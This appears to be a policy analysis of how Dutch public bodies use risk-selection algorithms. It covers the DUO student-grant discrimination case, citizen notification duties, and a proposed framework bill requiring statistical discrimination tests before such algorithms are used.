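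Van Marum also gave priority to selections meant to detect fraud, abuse and other irregularities. Agencies could postpone individual notices when they used risk selection to correct mistakes or offer help. This fits the motion, which mentions fraud checks, but Van Marum admitted that agencies cannot always separate these purposes. The risk model in the childcare benefits scandal looked for incorrect applications, and an agency could easily describe that as correcting mistakes.

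Help and enforcement can overlap at the benefits office. Since 2022 the office has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted the offer by June 2024. But colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). Under Van Marum's order of priorities, the office could wait to tell these parents that an algorithm had selected them.

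### Cost and gaming

Public bodies told the ministry that notifying citizens individually would often require major legal and technical changes, which some bodies might be unable to make. They also expected more questions from citizens. Van Marum gave no figure for the cost.

A standard sentence costs little to print, but the agency has to know which decisions it belongs in. That may be difficult, because agencies interviewed for a study in 2025 said they did not keep or share the results of risk selections. This protects people by keeping an old suspicion out of their other files, but an official who writes a decision months later may not know that an algorithm started the check. The agency could solve this by recording in the file that a selection took place and deleting the score.

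Public bodies can reasonably introduce personal explanations gradually because of their cost, but cost is a poor reason to delay the basic notice. Although Van Marum said public bodies must give this notice, he planned to work out with each organisation what was possible in the short term.

The other objection is that people could use the information to avoid detection. In the January debate, Vermeer of the farmers' party BBB asked how the tax authority could be open without showing tax evaders how it checks them. Kathmann answered that people must at least know that the authority had selected them. She said it could keep the first notice short and be fully open in the objection procedure. When Vermeer asked whether the authority could avoid publishing a guide to evading its checks, she agreed that it had room to do so.

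The objection has little force against the basic notice, because it tells Els nothing about the criteria. It is stronger against publishing criteria that people can easily manipulate, such as the deduction amount that triggers a check, than against publishing age, which nobody can change to escape attention. Kathmann's two-stage solution does not fully solve the problem, because a fraudster can also file an objection and then pass on what he learns. Review by a judge could help, because sensitive criteria could be examined without being revealed to everyone. Kathmann and Six Dijkstra asked for such a review in 2024 but left it out of the version that passed.

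### The review of administrative law

The government asked the public whether the General Administrative Law Act needed extra rules for algorithms, and the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties discussed the sixteen responses in a letter of 11 July 2025. Professor Meuwese and colleagues proposed extending article 3:46, on the duty to give reasons. A public body that used an algorithm to reach a decision would have to explain in plain language which data it had used and which rules it had applied. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom suggested something similar. The association of municipalities, VNG, asked for clear limits instead of open standards that officials and judges would have to interpret.

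Van Marum said he would investigate changes to the Act, but he left open whether the duty to explain should be the same when a public body uses an algorithm only to choose whom to check. Kathmann's proposal depends on the answer. He also kept the idea out of a bill on the Act that the government was already preparing, even though that bill dealt with the duty to give reasons.

In November he promised to report on progress before the summer recess of 2026. On 12 June his successor, Van der Burg, sent the House a letter on risk selection with the results of the 2025 study. The agencies interviewed said they did not mention risk selection in their decisions, although some were working on doing so. The study was small and came too early to show how agencies had responded to Van Marum's reply. On the motion, Van der Burg referred the House back to that reply. Officials had told him three days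 earlier that agencies had "not yet structurally" secured transparency or the prevention of discrimination, according to BZK's *Beslisnota Kamerbrief beleidsreactie op onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). Van der Burg promised to inform the House about the review of the Act in October 2026.

The EU's AI Act covers part of the gap. Organisations that use high-risk AI systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. In his November 2025 reply, Van Marum wrote that the duty would apply immediately to systems put into service from 2 August 2026, and to all high-risk systems from 2030. But few of the ministries' algorithms count as high-risk. Kathmann and Six Dijkstra included a separate duty to inform in their own bill, which they put out for public consultation three days before Van Marum replied.

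## The bill to make testing for discrimination compulsory

The consultation on the framework bill opened on 11 November 2025. In *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann set out how public bodies must test a risk-profiling algorithm before they use it, and when they must stop using it. The bill does not ban risk profiling, so an agency whose algorithm met the requirements could still use it to choose whom to check. In the explanatory memorandum, *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen, Memorie van toelichting*, they argue that profiling can make social provision more effective and affordable.

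The bill applies to public bodies and the partnerships in which they share data. It excludes every algorithm that counts as an AI system under the EU's AI Act, so it mostly covers rules that people wrote, such as a points list. Most of the high-impact algorithms that the ministries counted in 2025 are of this kind.

The idea of a scientific standard for government algorithms came from the coalition agreement of 2024. On 15 January 2025 the House asked the government to develop one by adopting a motion by Omtzigt and Six Dijkstra. The government had not shared a concrete plan when Six Dijkstra and Kathmann wrote their bill, so they proposed a standard themselves. The foundation Algorithm Audit, which already tests algorithms in much the same way, advised them. They also talked informally with staff of the AP, Amnesty International and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

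### The student grant checks

Their main example is DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents can get a higher grant, and DUO checks whether they live where they say they do. From 2010 to 2023 it used an algorithm to choose whom to check, based on education level, age and distance from the parents' home. Students at the two lowest levels of vocational education got a higher risk score.

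In 2023 journalists reported on 376 students who had a lawyer because DUO had accused them of misusing the grant. Of these, 367 had a migration background. Researchers then obtained figures from Statistics Netherlands (CBS). In 2014 students with a non-European migration background made up 22% of those entitled to the grant and 86% of those who lodged an objection with DUO. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann infer that DUO checked these students far more often. That is likely, but the students who objected are not a random sample of those DUO checked.

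The figures on the education criterion are more direct evidence. In 2014, 63.3% of the 16,023 students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European migration background, compared with 13.2% of the 104,814 university students. If DUO shifts its checks towards the vocational students, it checks more students with such a background, even though the criterion does not include origin. Education level is then a proxy for migration background, and using it is indirect discrimination unless DUO has an objective justification.

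DUO's hit rate does not provide such a justification, because it measures the whole process rather than what each criterion contributed. In 2014 random checks found misuse in 3.6% of cases, while the full DUO process found it in 38.9%. In 2017 the figures were 3.8% and 35.3%. The random samples can be used to test individual criteria, and they showed no statistical link between misuse and either education level or age. DUO's success probably came from the distance criterion or from the work its staff did after the algorithm made its selection.

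As a simplified example, suppose 3.6% of students misuse the grant, both at the lowest vocational levels and at university, and DUO checks 1,000 students. If it picks them at random from the two groups together, about 198 will have a non-European migration background. If it picks only vocational students, 633 will. DUO finds about 36 cases of misuse either way, so the criterion triples the number of checks on students with a non-European migration background without uncovering more misuse.

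The minister of education apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. In November the government announced more than €61 million in compensation for over 10,000 students.

The manual selection at DUO was also biased. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, cites an investigation which found that staff manually selected students with a non-European migration background for a home visit six times as often as other students. The bill requires an agency to measure unequal treatment by the algorithm. According to the memorandum, the agency may also measure later steps, but does not have to. Under these rules, DUO could have repaired its criteria without measuring the bias in its manual selection.

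### From the problem to the stop

| Step | What the agency must do | What it would have meant for DUO |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and alternatives | Define the problem, put a figure on it and consider less intrusive means | Explain why random checks were not enough |
| Model | Choose a model that officials can explain in ordinary language | Little difficulty, with three written criteria |
| Qualitative test | Exclude unsuitable traits | Justify education level, a known proxy |
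| Quantitative test | Compare with a random sample and measure unequal selection | Find no link between education level and misuse, but a large difference by origin |
| Justification | Weigh the benefits against the unequal treatment and the alternatives | Drop education level |
| Validation | Have an independent party check the work before use | Ask an internal expert team or an outside specialist |
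| Publication | Put the reasons and test results in the Algorithm Register and mention the algorithm in letters | Tell students which personal data it used |
| Monitoring | Repeat the tests and stop if the algorithm no longer meets the requirements | Repair and retest the algorithm before using it again |

In the qualitative test, an agency checks each trait against six grounds for excluding it. The law may forbid using the trait, or the trait may be a proxy that the agency cannot justify. There may be no sensible reason to connect it with breaking the rule. It may be subjective, like an official's score for how well groomed a welfare recipient looked. It may go out of date. Many hospitality workers claimed unemployment benefit during the pandemic, for example, but two years later they no longer stood out. Finally, the data may be unreliable, for instance when a recorded "violation" could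 be a mistake that someone later corrected.

Six Dijkstra and Kathmann list many known proxies for ethnic origin, including postcode, language skills, income, vocational education and a recently issued citizen service number. They treat pregnancy as a special case because it is so closely tied to sex that using it can amount to direct discrimination. Pregnancy soon came up again, in October 2026, when Bamenga and Neijenhuis (2026) asked ministers about press reports of discrimination at the enforcement department of the benefits agency UWV. In *De berichtgeving over discriminatie bij de afdeling Handhaving van UWV*, they asked whether selecting people by country of origin and pregnancy was discriminatory. Both traits should fail the qualitative test, before any statistical analysis.

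The quantitative test starts with a random sample, if the agency can take one. The agency then checks whether each trait is linked to breaking the rule and how well it predicts violations. It also measures whether the algorithm selects protected groups more often. The memorandum gives 95% confidence and 80% power as accepted norms for the test. At 95% confidence, a trait with no link to misuse has a 5% chance of passing anyway. At 80% power, the test finds a real link of a given size four times out of five. The bill does not include these figures and leaves the details of both tests to government regulations.

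The norms require many checks. Suppose 3.6% of one group misuse a grant and an agency wants to know whether the rate in another group is twice as high. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, it needs about 615 random checks in each group. A small municipality would struggle to do that for one trait, let alone several. Testing many traits also creates false positives, since on average one in twenty useless traits will pass. The memorandum does not correct for this. Several of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed asked for guidance on small datasets and many comparisons.

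A small sample protects citizens in one part of the test, because an agency that can't show that a trait predicts misuse has no evidence for using it. In the other part, an algorithm looks fair if the agency has too little data to show a significant difference between ethnic groups. The regulations should therefore require agencies to publish the margin of uncertainty around any difference they find.

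### Statistics and the law

In her report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, concludes that fairness measures can never replace the legal test for discrimination. With thousands of cases, even a difference of 0.1 percentage points can be statistically significant, and somebody still has to decide whether it matters.

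The choice of measure is a judgement too. In an example by Weerts, an algorithm selects 40% of men and 20% of women for a check:

| Group | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 20% |
| People who broke the rule | 60% | 50% |
| People who did not break the rule | 10% | 10% |

This algorithm treats men worse by demographic parity, a measure that compares how often each group is selected. But innocent men and women have the same chance of being checked. The difference arises mainly because more men break the rule in this example. DUO could not have defended its education criterion in this way, because the criterion had no link with misuse and so also led to more checks on innocent students with a migration background.

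Six Dijkstra and Kathmann chose demographic parity, if necessary with a comparison of people in similar circumstances. They write that the EU's Court of Justice regards it as the gold standard. Weerts is more cautious and says researchers generally think that a comparison under similar conditions comes closest to the court's approach, provided the agency chooses the right groups and outcomes.

The memorandum answers the objection that statistics cannot settle a legal question. It says that the measure only standardises the research and that the courts still make the normative judgement. It also warns that a higher hit rate does not automatically make an algorithm suitable or proportionate. That is a good answer, but elsewhere the memorandum promises a method that can establish scientifically whether an algorithm discriminates, and it says that an algorithm passes the justification test if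 the agency examines suitability, necessity and proportionality. Examining them is not enough, because the agency might find that the algorithm is unsuitable, unnecessary or disproportionate.

The bill has a more serious version of the same problem. Under article 5, an algorithm may not give protected groups a greater chance of facing a consequence of the decision-making process. Read literally, this forbids every difference, including those the law allows. Yet article 7 permits a proxy if the agency can justify it, and article 9 sets out the justification. Agencies need to know which rule takes precedence, because they must stop using an algorithm that does not meet the requirements. The simplest fix would be to have article 5 require only that differences be measured, and to use article 9 to judge whether they are justified.

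### Regression models and the AI Act

Article 6 requires "parametric" models, which have a fixed form and a limited number of weights that people can inspect. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann defend this with an example from Amsterdam. A self-learning model there gave someone a higher risk score for having lived at the same address for three years. Officials could see that the trait had raised the score but could not explain why. Weerts points out, however, that simple models can work well for the majority but less accurately for a minority, because they miss more complicated patterns.

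The bill's drafters name linear, logistic and polynomial regression as suitable models. In a regression, software calculates the weights from past cases. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, so some of these models may count as AI. If so, the bill would not apply to them. The drafters explain that an algorithm falls outside the Act if experts analyse the data and write the rules by hand. That includes a points list an official draws up after studying old files, but it is unclear whether it includes a list whose points are calculated by software.

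Six Dijkstra and Kathmann say the AI Act already regulates machine learning. But the Act reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems, while the bill excludes all AI systems. A self-learning AI system that is not high-risk could therefore fall outside both sets of tests. The tax authority's model in the childcare benefits scandal learned from examples of past applications, so the bill might not have covered it. Excluding only high-risk AI systems from the bill could close the gap.

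### Using ethnicity data to find discrimination

An agency cannot measure unequal selection by origin without data on origin. The GDPR generally forbids processing such data, and Weerts notes that Dutch law has no general exception for discrimination tests. Article 4 of the bill would create one. The agency could use the data only if strictly necessary and if other data, such as anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. It would have to restrict access to the data, not share them, and delete them once it had corrected the bias. These conditions closely follow those in the AI Act.

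The childcare benefits scandal is a reason to be cautious about collecting ethnicity data for fairness tests. The benefits office used nationality data to search for all Ghanaian applicants, and an agency that holds ethnicity data could be tempted to use them in an investigation. But without data on students' backgrounds, researchers in the DUO case could not have measured the effect of the education criterion.

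CBS can limit the risk by linking an agency's selection to the records CBS holds and returning figures for whole groups, so that the agency never sees an individual's origin. The bill mentions this route only for cases in which the agency cannot process the data itself. It should instead make CBS the first choice, even though the strict conditions in article 4 may lead to the same result in practice, since group figures will often be enough.

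### Enforcement by the AP and parliament

The AP would supervise compliance. It could issue an enforcement order, for example to get access to test results, and fine public bodies. It can already fine them for breaches of privacy law, but a penalty for failing to carry out the tests would be new. The bill sets no amounts and refers to the GDPR's rules on fines. Those rules are poorly suited to profiles of companies, which the bill also covers, because such profiles may contain no personal data.

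Fines go to the state. A fine would cost a municipality money, but a fine on a ministry would largely move money around within central government. The duty to stop using an algorithm is a stronger sanction, because an agency couldn't use it again until it had repaired and retested it. Neither the bill nor the memorandum deals with the AP's budget, although Kathmann had complained for years that the regulator had too little money.

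People whom an algorithm has profiled could also object and demand that the agency stop using it if it does not meet the requirements. Article 12 would help them by requiring letters to mention the algorithm, how it generally works and the personal data it used. This requirement goes further than the notice Van Marum promised, and could also cover someone who is only asked for documents and never gets a decision. However, Article 15 exempts selection procedures from the duty to tell people how to object, a gap that Kathmann and Six Dijkstra had presented as a problem in their motion of April 2024.

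Members of both houses of parliament could ask the responsible minister for access to an algorithm, confidentially if necessary. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann write in the memorandum that this includes the source code, but in the bill itself they refer to the "detailed working" of the algorithm. An agency could try to satisfy that wording with a description. Members could also ask the minister to publish the test results, with exceptions under the Open Government Act. The bill contains no rule on whether members may bring an expert. Few members can judge source code themselves, and in 2023 Kathmann had wanted specialists to do this work.

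### Bans, motions and voluntary tests

The bill meets only part of Amnesty International's demand for a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity and their proxies. It makes testing compulsory and excludes traits that the law forbids, but it allows proxies that an agency can justify.

A complete ban on proxies would be simpler to enforce, and agencies could not argue for exceptions. But many traits are proxies. Income is one of the listed proxies, and a benefits agency can hardly check an income-related benefit without looking at income. For such traits, a justification test makes more sense than a ban. That test depends on honest validation, which the bill allows an internal team to carry out. A team that answers to the managers who want the algorithm will find it harder to reject than an outsider would.

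The bill is also narrower than the human rights assessment Amnesty asked for. It deals mainly with discrimination, does not make the IAMA compulsory, and leaves out high-impact algorithms that do not profile people for risk.

A motion by Bamenga, of D66, and Stultiens, of Kathmann's own party, came close to the principle behind the bill. It asked the government to use risk profiling only where objective and transparent research had shown it to be effective, necessary and proportionate in that specific case, with a guarantee against discrimination. The state secretary for digitalisation responded on 14 March 2025 in *Appreciatie motie Bamenga/Stultiens over het uitsluitend gebruikmaken van risicoprofilering in specifieke gevallen* (Szabó, 2025). He had no objection and left the motion to the House. He wrote that safeguards were already a condition for risk selection, but that the motion added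 to existing policy. He mainly listed the government's framework, the IAMA and the Algorithm Register as instruments. Unlike the motion, the bill specifies a method, a supervisor and a penalty.

The government has continued to rely on voluntary testing. In June 2026 the interior minister, Heerma, called on public bodies to sign up for a discrimination test designed by the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, according to Nieuws.nl's *Heerma roept overheden op* (2026). The commission had published a critical report on data-driven profiling in May, which a Senate committee discussed with former commission members in September, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026). The test can help agencies that want to find their mistakes, but because it is voluntary, agencies that fear the result can skip it.

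### Status of the bill

The consultation text was not ready for a vote. The fourth paragraph of Article 2 is empty, although the memorandum explains what it should contain, and the sections on other laws and final provisions are blank. The bill also gives the wrong number for the AI Act (2024/1698 instead of 2024/1689). Existing algorithms would have to comply only from a date that the government sets by royal decree, and the lack of a final deadline is risky given the slow response to Kathmann's motions.

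Six Dijkstra's party, NSC, lost all its seats in the election two weeks before the consultation opened. That left Kathmann, who now sits for PRO, to take the bill further. It is unclear whether she has formally introduced it. Joop's *PRO bindt de strijd aan met Big Tech* describes a separate bill by Kathmann, which targets technology companies' use of endless scrolling and other addictive design.
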